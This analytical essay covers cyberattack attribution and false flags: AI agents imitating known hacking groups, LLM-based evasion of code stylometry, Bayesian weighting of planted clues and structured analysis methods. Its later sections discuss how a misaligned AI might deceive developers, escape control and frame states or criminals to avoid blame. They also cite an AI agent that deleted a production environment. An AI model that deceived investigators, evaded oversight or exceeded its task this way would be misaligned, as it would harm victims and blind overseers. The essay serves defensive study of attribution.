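Rid and Buchanan's argument gives two reasons to think that an attribution based on the whole picture will often survive forgery, though they do not explicitly claim this. First, the intruder controls only part of the evidence and has to keep that part consistent with the rest. Second, one mistake by the intruder is enough to give investigators a lead. Their examples include a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous who once forgot to turn on an anonymising service before logging in to a chat system, which revealed a real IP address to the FBI.

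The argument about mistakes rests on solved cases, which leave out any forgery that worked. Rid and Buchanan admit that attribution gets harder as the adversary gets better. They also say that only states can gather enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence. A private firm with one victim's hard drives may therefore have only evidence that the intruder could have edited.

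Having more sources also does not protect investigators from their own expectations. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials discovering that local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco. The officials might assume that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence did not show it. *Cyber Attribution* (2020), a study based on interviews with British specialists, recommends bringing political and technical experts together to identify false flags. Working together could expose an implausible motive, but it could also add more people who share the same suspicion.

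Whole-picture attribution is therefore strongest when some of the sources are beyond the intruder's reach, however many sources there are in total.

### AI agents posing as known groups

Imitating a group's methods used to take a team that had studied them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do it from public descriptions. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the profiles of five state groups from MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods: Sofacy, Sandworm, Lazarus, the Russian group APT29 and the Chinese group APT41. Each agent attacked a simulated network for about five and a half hours while another AI agent, with a 30-minute head start, defended it.

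The researchers ran 20 trials, one for every combination of the five profiles, two networks and two defending models. The agents broke into the simulated company network in all ten attempts and took full control of 2 to 12 machines. On the military network, which had stronger internal barriers, the defenders won or the attack stalled in all ten.

On the company network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The match was highest for APT29 (33 of 41 techniques) and lowest for Lazarus (21 of 38). The paper concludes that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and that false flags become "trivially accessible" to anyone who has such a model.

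The results support a weaker claim. All the agents began by scanning the network, looking for running services and guessing passwords. These three techniques appear in all five profiles, so they raise every agent's score without helping to tell the groups apart. None of the 20 trials used an agent without a profile, so it is unclear how well an ordinary AI attacker would have matched a profile by chance. The researchers describe "pass the hash", a way of using stolen password data, as distinctive of the agent posing as Sofacy, but their records show that agents posing as Lazarus, APT41 and Sandworm used it too.

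The agents also left out most of what was in their assigned profiles. Across the trials, they used only 4 to 34 percent of the relevant techniques in each profile. No agent used custom malware, encrypted its control traffic or tried to frustrate later forensic work, and none got in through a deceptive email, though one tried. Investigators recognise real groups partly by such behaviour. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about false flags. They did not ask human analysts to attribute the attacks, so nobody knows how many the agents would have fooled. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a company that supplies cybersecurity models, including one of the two defenders.

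The study may also understate what a determined forger could do. The researchers told the agents to follow a profile, not to deceive an investigator, and left stealthier instructions to future work. Later models may imitate better. A preliminary repeat with different software around the model reproduced distinctive behaviour for two of the five groups.

The evidence is stronger that the agents resembled one another. In eight of the ten company trials, they took over Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to manage their machines, and sent commands through it, though no profile told them to. If many real attackers adopt the same few models, their methods may converge, and analysts will find it harder to tell them apart even if nobody planned it. An unusual habit shared by agents running on one model might also give investigators a new clue that a model was at work.

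AI does not necessarily make the analyst's job easier. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how specific published behaviours are to particular groups, tested a language model for extracting techniques from threat reports. From a report on the group Lyceum, the model produced 11 techniques, seven of them wrong. An analyst who relied on such a list would be comparing an attack with things the group had never done.

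### Who wrote the code?

Code stylometry tries to identify programmers by their coding habits. Researchers collect programs by known authors, measure features of the code, and train a classifier to predict who wrote a new program. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) lists the features that such systems use. Some are superficial, such as how often particular strings of characters occur or how the author writes comments. Others are structural, such as a preference for one kind of loop over another. Researchers can also run the program and record its requests to the operating system, which helps when the author has disguised the code's text.

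Malware analysts have used similar traits for years. A list presented at the security conference Black Hat (2015) includes grammar mistakes in error messages, memory allocation habits and the way a program checks which version of Windows it is on. But analysts usually have only the compiled program. Compiling removes comments and often the names the programmer chose, so a method that works on source code may do worse on malware.

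A language model can rewrite a program in a different style. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) tested whether programs rewritten by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would escape a classifier trained to recognise the original programmers. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. The researchers also checked whether the rewritten programs still worked, and found it hard to preserve their function. Both models are several generations old, so this is probably easier now.

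Avoiding recognition is easier than framing a particular person. A forger can avoid recognition by moving away from their own style in any direction, but to frame someone they need samples of that person's work and must imitate the style closely enough to pass whatever test the investigator uses.

Research on ordinary prose has not settled how well models can manage such impersonation. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) endorses an earlier finding that language models undermine the idea that writing style is a stable, hard-to-forge fingerprint. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The dispute matters for ransom notes, deceptive emails and the statements of invented activists, but results on prose may not carry over to code.

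Language models can also help identify who wrote a piece of code. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tested them on this task with no examples, with a few examples, and in a tournament. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* instead covers identifying which AI model wrote a program. Because many people use the same model, identifying it would not identify the attacker, but investigators could learn which company to ask for provider-side records, the logs held by whoever ran the model.

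### Which clues AI makes cheaper

Language models make the clues that were already easiest to fake even easier. A forger no longer needs a native speaker to write a convincing threat in Korean or Farsi. A model can also keep hundreds of small details consistent, and could check build metadata against the rest of a program, which the forgers of the Rich header failed to do. This requires little ability beyond what current coding agents have.

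Invented groups also become more believable. The CyberCaliphate aroused suspicion because it had no history. Writing years of plausible posts for a fictional movement used to take a lot of work, but an AI agent could do it with little human labour. However, platforms record when an account was opened, and other people may have saved copies of its pages. A forger who wants a group with a five-year history therefore generally still has to open an account five years in advance or steal one that is already that old.

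Working hours may lose more value as evidence than any other clue if the attacker is an AI. Human hackers pretending to be in Shanghai have to keep Shanghai hours for months, and will occasionally slip. A software agent doesn't sleep and can follow any timetable. Subtler habits seem harder for an agent to fake. In *Synthetic APTs*, agents with five different profiles kept falling into the same behaviour.

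Technical skill is also weaker evidence of who is responsible than it used to be. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade wrote in 2016 that exploiting an unknown flaw immediately set an attacker apart from ordinary ones. Balassone and colleagues report that Google has since documented an exploit of this kind that AI developed. As AI models make these exploits easier to find, investigators will have less reason to infer that a state was behind a sophisticated break-in, although Stuxnet's makers would still have needed centrifuges to test it on.

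Private code and real servers remain hard to fake as clues because a forger has to get hold of them. AI could make them easier to steal, since an agent that can break into a company may be able to break into a hacking group. Even then, the forger has to avoid leaving its own traces on the captured servers, which Turla failed to do.

The choice of targets is even harder to fake. An AI agent can attack a dozen extra victims to create a misleading pattern, with much less effort than a human team would need. But its real targets are still among the victims, and each additional intrusion is another chance of discovery. The exception is an attacker whose aims already match those of the party it imitates. Stealing money looks like crime whoever does it, so a thief who poses as another thief doesn't need to hide the motive.

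A forger who imitates a group from public descriptions has the least effect on evidence from inside the group. If an intelligence service is reading the Lazarus Group's messages, even a perfect copy of a Lazarus attack will not put any planning into those messages. The absence of planning would be a reason to doubt that Lazarus was responsible, though not proof, since the service may be missing some of the group's communications. To remove that doubt, the forger would have to find out what the service was watching and feed it false messages as well.

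## Weighing a clue that may have been planted

Kaspersky could prove that the header in Olympic Destroyer was a copy because it was inconsistent with the rest of the program. Forgers usually leave no such proof, so an investigator who finds a known group's code in some malware may be unable to tell whether that group put it there. The code is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely each suspect was to leave it, including suspects who might have planted it.

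### Bayes' rule and an invented case

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its odds form compares two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose two suspects seem equally likely, and investigators find a clue that the first was ten times as likely to leave as the second. The odds are now ten to one that the first did it. A clue that both were equally likely to leave does not change the odds, however striking it looks.

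With more than two suspects, it is easier to multiply each suspect's prior by the chance that this suspect would leave the clue, then divide each product by the sum of the products.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company finds malware on its network containing an encryption routine that researchers have seen only in the work of group L, a state hacking team. Before finding the routine, the investigators gave L a 0.30 probability of being responsible, a rival state 0.50, criminals 0.19 and a misaligned AI 0.01. L uses the routine in 80 percent of its attacks. Any other attacker would produce it by coincidence in one attack in a thousand.

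If nobody ever planted evidence, L would almost certainly be responsible. L scores 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the other three together score 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007, so L has 99.7 percent of the total.

Now suppose that some other actor, X, might plant the mark. Call the chance of this f, and the chance of coincidence b. If X plants the mark, investigators will find it. If X does not, which has probability 1 − f, the mark can still turn up by coincidence. Adding the two cases gives

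P(mark, if X did it) = f + (1 − f)b

Suppose f is 0.2 for the rival state, 0.02 for criminals, and 0.5 for the AI. The value for criminals is low because they seldom care which government gets the blame, and the value for the AI is high because it might want to steer investigators away from its developer.

| Suspect | Prior | f | Chance of the mark | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
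| Group L | 0.30 | – | 0.8 | 0.2400 | 68.7% |
| Rival state | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2008 | 0.1004 | 28.7% |
| Criminals | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.0210 | 0.0040 | 1.1% |
| Misaligned AI | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.0050 | 1.4% |

L is still the leading suspect, but the chance that someone else did it has risen from about 1 in 300 to almost 1 in 3.

Once planting is possible, the rarity of the mark barely matters. Without planting, the likelihood ratio between L and the rival state was 0.8 / 0.001, or 800. With planting, it is about 4. If the mark turned up by coincidence only once in a million attacks, the first ratio would rise to 800,000, but the second would still be about 4. Kaspersky's perfect match, which no other known file shared, was therefore weaker evidence against Lazarus than it looked. Checking millions of other files can show that b is tiny, but it can't be used to estimate f.

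Finding the mark would raise the AI's probability to only 2.8 percent, even if the AI were certain to plant it. L leaves the mark 80 percent of the time, so an imitator that always leaves it is only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times as likely to do so. The odds between the AI and L move from 1 in 30 to 1 in 24. Most of the AI's small rise comes from the rival state and the criminals becoming less likely, because they plant the mark less often. A well-imitated mark can protect an AI, but finding one gives investigators hardly any reason to suspect an AI in particular. The probability they assigned to the AI beforehand matters much more. If they had started it at 10 percent and reduced the others in proportion, it would have ended at 14 percent.

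### Where the value of f comes from

The answer depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured. The next table changes only the rival state's f.

| Rival state's f | Group L | Rival state | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 29% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 50% | 1.0% |

The rival state becomes a more likely culprit than L when f reaches about 0.48. Two competent analysts could therefore agree on every fact about the malware and still name different culprits if they estimate f differently.

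The Cipher Brief's *How Spy Agency Hackers Pose as Anybody* points out that successful false flags don't look like false flags, so counting the known ones would underestimate how common they are. An estimate of zero would also be wrong, because some forgeries are already on record.

People can also overestimate f. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) applied experimental psychology to military deception and found reasons why people err in both directions. Successful tricks are easy to remember, while historians rarely write about the times an enemy didn't try one. Deception is also a satisfying explanation for confusing events because it makes accidents and blunders seem planned.

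Heuer cites the deception scholar Barton Whaley, who studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. In ten of them, detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets of plans that were fake and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Ten cases is a small sample, and a collection of surprises will include many wrong guesses. But the pattern suggests that being more suspicious may not fix the problem. Heuer argues that a suspicious analyst is likely to reject evidence that doesn't fit existing beliefs, and a good deceiver will have made the false evidence fit them.

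The term f is the chance that X plants this particular mark, which is easy to confuse with the higher chance that X plants any mark. If an AI framed somebody in half its attacks and chose evenly among ten groups, its f for L would be only 0.05. In the invented case, that lowers the probability that the AI was the attacker from 1.4 percent to about 0.15 percent.

A second mark can mislead investigators further if they treat it as independent of the first. Suppose they also find a server setup that L uses in 80 percent of its attacks, whether or not it leaves the first mark. Counting both marks as separate evidence gives odds of about 9.5 to 1 for L over the rival state. But a rival that planted the first mark would probably have planted the second too. If it always plants both or neither, the correct odds are about 1.9 to 1, slightly lower than the 2.4 to 1 after the first mark alone. The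 odds fall because L leaves the second mark in only 80 percent of the attacks where it leaves the first, or 64 percent of all its attacks, while a rival that plants the first always plants the second.

### What a proven forgery changes

Now suppose the company sends the encryption routine to examiners, who study it the way Kaspersky studied the Rich header. Assume that they wrongly call 1 percent of genuine marks forged and catch half of all planted marks, whoever planted them.

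| Suspect | Before the examination | No flaw found | Forgery found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group L | 69% | 81% | 4% |
| Rival state | 29% | 17% | 88% |
| Criminals | 1.1% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Misaligned AI | 1.4% | 0.9% | 4% |

A single finding, that somebody forged the mark, reverses the case. It points to the rival state because the rival state was already the most likely attacker among those who might plant the mark. Its prior times its f is 0.1, compared with 0.005 for the AI.

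A capable AI might forge better than people do. If examiners caught its forgeries only 5 percent of the time, finding a forgery would lower the probability that such an AI was involved to about 0.5 percent, half of what it was before anyone saw the mark, because a forgery that examiners can detect is more likely to come from a less careful forger. If they found no flaw, the probability would be 1.6 percent, hardly more than before. Either way, investigators would learn almost nothing about whether such an AI was involved by examining the mark.

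Investigators may also fail to lower their suspicion of L from 69 percent to the 4 percent that the arithmetic requires. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. The participants went on believing these scores even after the experimenters admitted making them up. A company that has spent a week thinking of L as the intruder might similarly go on suspecting L after the evidence has been discredited.

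### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Few investigators put numbers on their suspicions. Many intelligence analysts learn a simpler method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer described in a chapter of the same name in a 1999 book based on articles for the CIA. ACH is meant to stop analysts from choosing a favourite explanation and then collecting support for it. Analysts who do this find plenty of support but fail to notice that most of it fits other explanations equally well.

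Analysts start by listing every reasonable hypothesis, then the evidence and arguments for and against each. Next they draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They fill it in one row at a time, asking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. They delete rows that fit every hypothesis, because that evidence doesn't help choose between them. In Heuer's analogy, a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has.

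Then they read down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely. Heuer calls this only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest, and insists that analysts make the decision themselves rather than defer to the matrix. Finally, they check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and name future observations that would change the result.

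Planted evidence makes the count fail in one of two ways, depending on which hypotheses the analyst lists. The matrix below applies the method to Olympic Destroyer as it looked in mid-February 2018, before Kaspersky tested the header. C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

| Evidence | Lazarus | Russia, with no disguise | Russia, posing as Lazarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header identical to a Lazarus sample | C | I | C |
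| Wiper resembling a Lazarus wiper | C | I | C |
| File name resembling one from a Lazarus bank theft | C | I | C |
| Kim Jong-un's sister at the ceremony | I | C | C |
| Weak password stored in the worm | I | C | C |
| Inconsistencies | 2 | 3 | 0 |

An analyst who lists only the first two hypotheses will pick Lazarus. Each planted clue adds another inconsistency to the true explanation, so a forger who knows the method can make that explanation look weaker by planting more.

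Adding the third hypothesis gives the right answer here, but for a bad reason. That hypothesis has no inconsistencies because it can explain any evidence. Resemblances to Lazarus are part of the disguise, and differences are mistakes in it. The hypotheses that China or a misaligned AI was posing as Lazarus would also score zero. Heuer noted this problem in 1981, writing that a deception hypothesis, once assumed, is "almost immune to disconfirmation". Counting inconsistencies doesn't penalise such a hypothesis for needing an extra assumption, but Bayes' rule does, by multiplying by f.

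### Adding checks for deception

Heuer's method gives analysts some protection against deception by keeping it on the list of hypotheses until something disproves it, or at least until a systematic search finds no sign of it. An analyst should not reject deception merely because no sign of it has turned up, since a good deception would leave few. The chapter's example is India's nuclear tests in 1998. The US intelligence community had seen no indication that India would test soon, but that is also what it would have seen if India was hiding its preparations.

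Analysts can also note beside each piece of evidence how easily someone could have faked it and who had reason to. When they check which evidence their conclusion depends on, Heuer tells them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a possible deception as its planner would.

In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) of MITRE, a US research organisation, considered this protection inadequate. They worried that ACH could even make analysts easier to deceive. Their example assumes that uranium enrichment releases krypton gas. Analysts detect krypton in a country and conclude that the country is probably enriching uranium. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so a country with many pipelines might release it without enriching any uranium. A government could even release some deliberately, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours. Analysts who ask only how well the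 gas fits enrichment will miss both possibilities.

Their version, ACH-CD, adds deception hypotheses and a catch-all called "Other" to the list. Analysts also estimate how probable each item of evidence is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false. The second estimate includes f. Their criticism is slightly unfair, because Heuer's row-by-row comparison already has analysts check whether other hypotheses would explain the evidence, and the chapter suggests using probabilities where they help. But analysts can catch a forgery this way only if forgery is one of the listed hypotheses.

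Stech and Elsässer also distinguish local deception from global deception. A broken sensor or a lying informer produces one false report, while an adversary's plan affects many sources over a long period. A single report may look the same in both cases, so analysts have to look for a pattern. By this reasoning, one wrong timestamp in a piece of malware could come from a badly set clock, but wrong timestamps, borrowed code and foreign-language text that all point to the same group are more likely to be deliberate. Missing evidence is also part of the pattern. In *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, McNaught (2011) found that performance improved when the analysis included evidence that investigators should have seen but did not.

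A later checklist by the former analyst Randy Pherson is easier to use. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* lists its four parts: motive, opportunity and means; past opposition practices; manipulability of sources; and evaluation of evidence. The first two help analysts estimate f. Analysts can now draw on a record of the GRU's earlier disguises, but for a misaligned AI they would depend much more on arguments about its motives.

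*Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter, 2016) proposes questions specifically for cyberattacks. In military deception, even an inflatable aircraft takes resources to make and move, while a false clue in a computer takes a few keystrokes. Porter therefore suggests looking past the traces to the organisation that an operation would have required. Porter says analysts should ask how many people it took to work at that pace and keep it secret, who could have paid them, and whether the supposed attacker had better technology than the victim. APT29's deceptive emails could pass for ordinary spam, and the group mostly used tools that any hacker could get, but its size showed in how fast it worked, how quickly it recovered when victims threw it out, and how carefully it chose technical staff as targets.

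These were good questions in 2016, but they are only reliable if doing a lot of work takes many people. A single criminal running many AI agents, or an AI acting for itself, could now keep up the pace of a government department. Porter's test would then suggest that a state was responsible even though no state was involved.

Little is known about whether any of these methods makes analysts more accurate. RAND, a US policy research institute, found that intelligence agencies strongly promoted such structured techniques but had made little effort to check whether the techniques improved analysis.

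### Automated attribution at a hacking contest

Researchers can rarely measure how often attributions are wrong, because they do not know who carried out most real attacks. Hacking contests avoid this problem. At DEFCON, a security conference in Las Vegas, teams play "capture the flag", in which each team defends a server running deliberately flawed programs while breaking into the other teams' servers. The organisers record all the traffic, so they know who attacked whom.

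In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015), Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues used the recordings from 2013, which contain about 10 million attacks by 20 teams. For each attack, they counted the bytes and processor instructions in the payload, the code the attacker sent. They trained classifiers on the first 90 percent of the attacks against each team and tested them on the last 10 percent. The best classifier, a random forest, identified the right attacker 37 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for random guessing among the 19 possible attackers.

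Nunes and colleagues blame most of the errors on deception, but they call an attack deceptive whenever several teams used the same payload against the same target, which was true of just under 35 percent of the distinct attacks. A team that spotted a working payload in its own traffic could turn it on others within minutes, perhaps only to score points and without caring who got the blame. The formula with f works the same way whether or not the team meant to deceive, since the copied payload misleads the classifier regardless.

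The claim about errors is also weaker than it sounds. Almost 90 percent of all attacks reused a payload that another team had used first, so these attacks would account for most of the errors even if they were no harder to attribute than the rest.

The researchers then removed some of the copies from the training data. Keeping only the three most frequent users of each payload raised accuracy to 42 percent. Keeping only the first user lowered it to 34 percent, so the copies evidently contained useful information about which users tended to copy which payloads.

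In a second study, *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution*, Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues (2016) did better by writing rules about the copying that hold unless other evidence contradicts them. One rule makes the most frequent user of a copied payload a suspect, and another rules out teams that usually take longer to copy than the time that has passed. The approach grew out of Shakarian, Simari and colleagues (2014), *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare*, which separates uncertain facts from the competing arguments built on them. The framework would give a probability to a hint in some malware that a certain country made it, and treat the claim that the country carried out the attack as a conclusion that another argument can defeat.

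The rules cut the 19 suspects to about six, and the random forest then chose among them. Accuracy rose to 50 percent, then to 53 percent with better rules for unfamiliar payloads, and to 62 percent when the researchers grouped teams that copied at similar speeds.

The first set of rules kept the real attacker on the shortlist only about 66 percent of the time, and the final set 78 percent. When the attacker was missing, no classifier could have found it. Attribution was still easier in the contest than in real life, because the researchers knew all 20 teams and had records of earlier attacks by each. A misaligned AI that nobody had thought of would be like an unknown 21st team.

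### The double bluff

Proof that a group's mark was forged seems to clear that group, so a group could plant a bad forgery of its own mark to avoid blame. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had done this and rejected the idea.

The invented case shows that badly forging one's own mark is usually a poor gamble. If L had left no mark, the investigators would have put the probability that it was responsible at about 9 percent. If L plants a bad forgery of its own mark, that probability falls to 4 percent when they notice the forgery and rises to 81 percent when they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The gamble makes more sense for a group that expects everyone to blame it anyway.

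A double bluffer also can't count on the target noticing the deception it was meant to notice. Heuer recounts how British intelligence controlled several German agents in the Second World War and decided to expose one of them, hoping to make the others look more trustworthy. The British had him behave more and more blatantly, but the Germans kept believing he was loyal.

The trick also becomes less useful once investigators allow for it. If they think L forges its own mark in one attack out of ten, a proven forgery leaves a 24 percent chance that L was responsible, instead of 4 percent, and a 70 percent chance that the rival state was. If they think L does it in one attack out of a hundred, the chance that L was responsible is about 7 percent. Investigators can always imagine another layer, such as a rival that forges L's mark badly so that L appears to be double bluffing. Each layer needs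 its own probability, which should be small unless there is evidence that someone plans attacks that way.

An attacker may benefit without forging anything if people suspect that its real traces were planted. Some of the traces in the 2014 Sony attack pointed to North Korean networks, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Porter recalls that many experts and even some security companies doubted this, because the traces could be explained as an attempt to frame the country. If the FBI was right, those doubts made it easier for North Korea to deny the attack.

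## Would a misaligned AI hide behind an ordinary explanation?

In the invented case with group L, a misaligned AI was assumed to plant another attacker's mark in half of its attacks. Investigators can't find this rate by counting cases, because nobody has confirmed an attack by an AI that acted for itself and hid. They have to estimate it from what such an AI would be trying to do and what drawbacks a disguise would have for it.

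### The argument that it would hide

The case for expecting a disguise has three premises:

1. If people discover that an AI is pursuing aims of its own, they will shut it down or retrain it, and it will probably fail to achieve those aims.
2. An AI that plans well can foresee this, so it will avoid discovery.
3. When it has to do something that people will notice, its cheapest cover is an explanation that investigators already believe.

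If all three are true, a capable misaligned AI's attacks will usually look like the work of states or criminals, or like faults and mistakes.

The first two premises come from older work on AI safety, especially the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, developers test such an AI in a closed environment, see only good behaviour and let it out. A safe AI would have passed the same tests, so the developers could not tell from the results which kind they had built. *Treacherous Turn*, a short summary of the idea, adds that an agent has a reason to seem friendly until it can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence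 8*, Bostrom's account of how a takeover might unfold includes a phase of "covert preparation", in which the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes if it needs to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a similar story about an AI that escapes from its developer and gathers resources in secret.

Soares argued in an earlier essay that developers may not be able to prevent this by training an AI not to deceive. In his example, an AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory, where human operators read the longest instructions first, which causes delays. The developers have trained the AI to drop any thought that resembles deception, so it can't plan to get around the operators. It treats the delays as a scheduling problem and translates that into an abstract puzzle. It then finds that long instructions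 go through if it sends them on a particular weekday after a dozen short ones, and so evades review without thinking about deceiving anyone. Soares considers the details implausible, but his general claim is that if deceiving people would help an AI reach its goals, a good problem-solver may end up doing it by combining steps that each look harmless.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has described three ways in which an AI's good behaviour could mislead its developers. In the mildest, the AI only wants to score well on its current task, and it behaves because it expects to lose points if caught cheating. In the next, which researchers call deceptive alignment, it has a longer-term aim and scores well so that nobody interferes. In the most severe, called gradient hacking, it also sabotages its own training to protect that aim. Karnofsky thought the first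 very likely and the others progressively less so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that deceptive alignment had a 25 percent chance of becoming a major problem early, a 25 percent chance of mattering only in the distant future, and a 50 percent chance of being prevented by simple precautions or never happening.

These distinctions matter for attribution because an AI that only cares about its current task has no reason to mislead investigators who arrive a month later. According to Karnofsky, it might acquire one if developers discover misbehaviour in audits long after the event and train the AI against it, because the AI may then learn to plan for audits.

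### Deceiving developers and deceiving investigators

Bostrom's passage and the essays by Soares and Karnofsky are about an AI that misleads the people who build and supervise it. None of them describes an AI that frames another attacker. Bostrom comes closest with an AI that expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. Such an AI might disguise sabotage as a bug, deliberately malfunctioning in a "reassuring way" so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust the next system more. This would be an exception to the first premise, since the AI can achieve its aims even if people shut it down.

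The third premise therefore needs separate support. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) provides some by pointing out that defence planners prepare for hostile people, whether or not those people work for a state, but overlook the possibility of a powerful AI that directs itself.

A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (AI systems that could run long hacking campaigns without human help) includes a fictional scenario that shows what this blind spot could lead to. In 2029, a US intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes during a test. Months later, researchers notice a new attacker that tends to target cloud providers. Western researchers name it after an earlier Chinese campaign and assume the Chinese army is responsible, until Chinese researchers report attacks on their own companies. The Western researchers blame the kind of attacker that has done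 such things before, and the scenario doesn't mention any planted evidence.

If that can happen, investigators might settle on an ordinary explanation for an AI's attack even if the AI plants no clues. That makes the argument's conclusion more plausible, but it weakens the case for expecting forgeries, because the AI would have less reason to plant them.

The report also predicts that attribution will become harder as such agents spread, partly because many copies of an agent are difficult to connect to one operator. It suggests that easier denial would encourage more attacks. It describes its ideas about imitation as speculative, but states with fair confidence that an AI could plant Korean text or work North Korean hours more easily than a team of Russians could. Imitating a group's deeper habits, it suggests, might depend on the agent's training data and general hacking skill.

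Most of this concerns agents that people control. The discussion of escaped agents focuses on survival and mentions deception mainly as a means to it. An escaped agent might feed false intelligence to the people trying to shut it down. It might also pose as a human criminal gang to rent computers from corrupt officials who would hesitate to do business with an AI. That disguise is meant to deceive the officials, but it could also mislead investigators.

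### Reasons to expect no disguise

Blame matters to an AI only if people can act on it. An engineer can shut down an AI that runs on its developer's own computers. If it has copies on machines in a dozen countries, people may know exactly what it is and still be unable to stop it. The 2026 report predicts that an escaped agent will put avoiding shutdown ahead of avoiding detection. It might run on hundreds of hijacked cloud accounts at once and keep replacing the ones that providers close. Such an agent would have to hide the connections between its copies, but not the fact that it was an AI. By this reasoning, a disguise is most useful while an AI can attack and people can still stop it. Nobody knows how long that period would last.

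A misaligned AI might also be too impatient or too narrow in its aims to plan a disguise. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) study how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They cite an incident from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. They don't report any attempt to hide this. More capable agents will not necessarily be more careful. Bollinger and colleagues worry about an escaped agent that seeks resources whatever the consequences, does enormous damage and fails because it has no sense of strategy. People would probably notice such an agent quickly.

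A patient AI might instead attack nothing. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI that doesn't age could plan further ahead than people usually do, and might prefer restraint. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions that they never meant to give up. An AI could therefore gain a great deal of influence by doing its job well, without deceiving anyone, and investigators would have no incident to explain. Waiting is also risky, because developers often replace their models within a year. An AI that wants to wait for decades must first copy itself somewhere safe or be confident that its successors will share its aims.

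Framing someone also creates evidence that investigators can check, as the copied header in Olympic Destroyer did. A framed government can search its own records, question its own hackers and assign an intelligence agency to investigate, so a false accusation might bring in better investigators than the attack alone would have.

If people believe the accusation, the result could be worse for the AI. It needs electricity, chips and working networks, and a war between major powers would threaten all three. The 2026 report warns that people might blame a rival state for an escaped agent's intrusion into systems linked to nuclear command, when leaders have only minutes to decide. Most AIs with long-term aims would have good reason to avoid provoking such a crisis. An exception would be an AI that aims to cause one, such as the report's hypothetical escaped military agent that still has the goal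 of starting a war between two countries through false-flag attacks.

### Would its speed give it away?

Bollinger and colleagues assess 12 observable traces that might reveal an AI behind an attack, drawing on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security and intelligence. An AI's pace might reveal it despite a good disguise, because it can work around the clock and attack many targets at once, but they give continuous activity at a non-human pace a low rating for detection because it is "easily mimicked". An AI can also slow down. They give a high rating to two other signs: doing far more than a task requires, and using a government's level of skill for a trivial purpose. They describe their framework as exploratory, and nobody has tested any of these ratings on a real case.

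Even reliable evidence that an AI carried out an attack would not show that the AI was misaligned. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably run by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Those agents worked at machine speed, but they were working for people. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the victim of a malicious agent sees its requests or messages but has no direct way to connect them to whoever is responsible. The victim would see the same kind of thing if no one were behind the agent, and so would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

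A misaligned AI may therefore no longer need to pass for a human. "Criminals using AI" is now an ordinary explanation, and investigators who notice superhuman speed will consider it first. The AI would only have to hide that nobody was giving it orders. If it worked through a stolen account, the first name investigators found would be a real customer's. Balassone and colleagues expect methods to converge, which would also make one unsupervised agent harder to pick out.

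### Which of the four ways fits best

An attacker can avoid blame by framing a known group, posing as unnamed criminals, making the damage look like a fault, or going undetected. The argument supports some of these more strongly than others.

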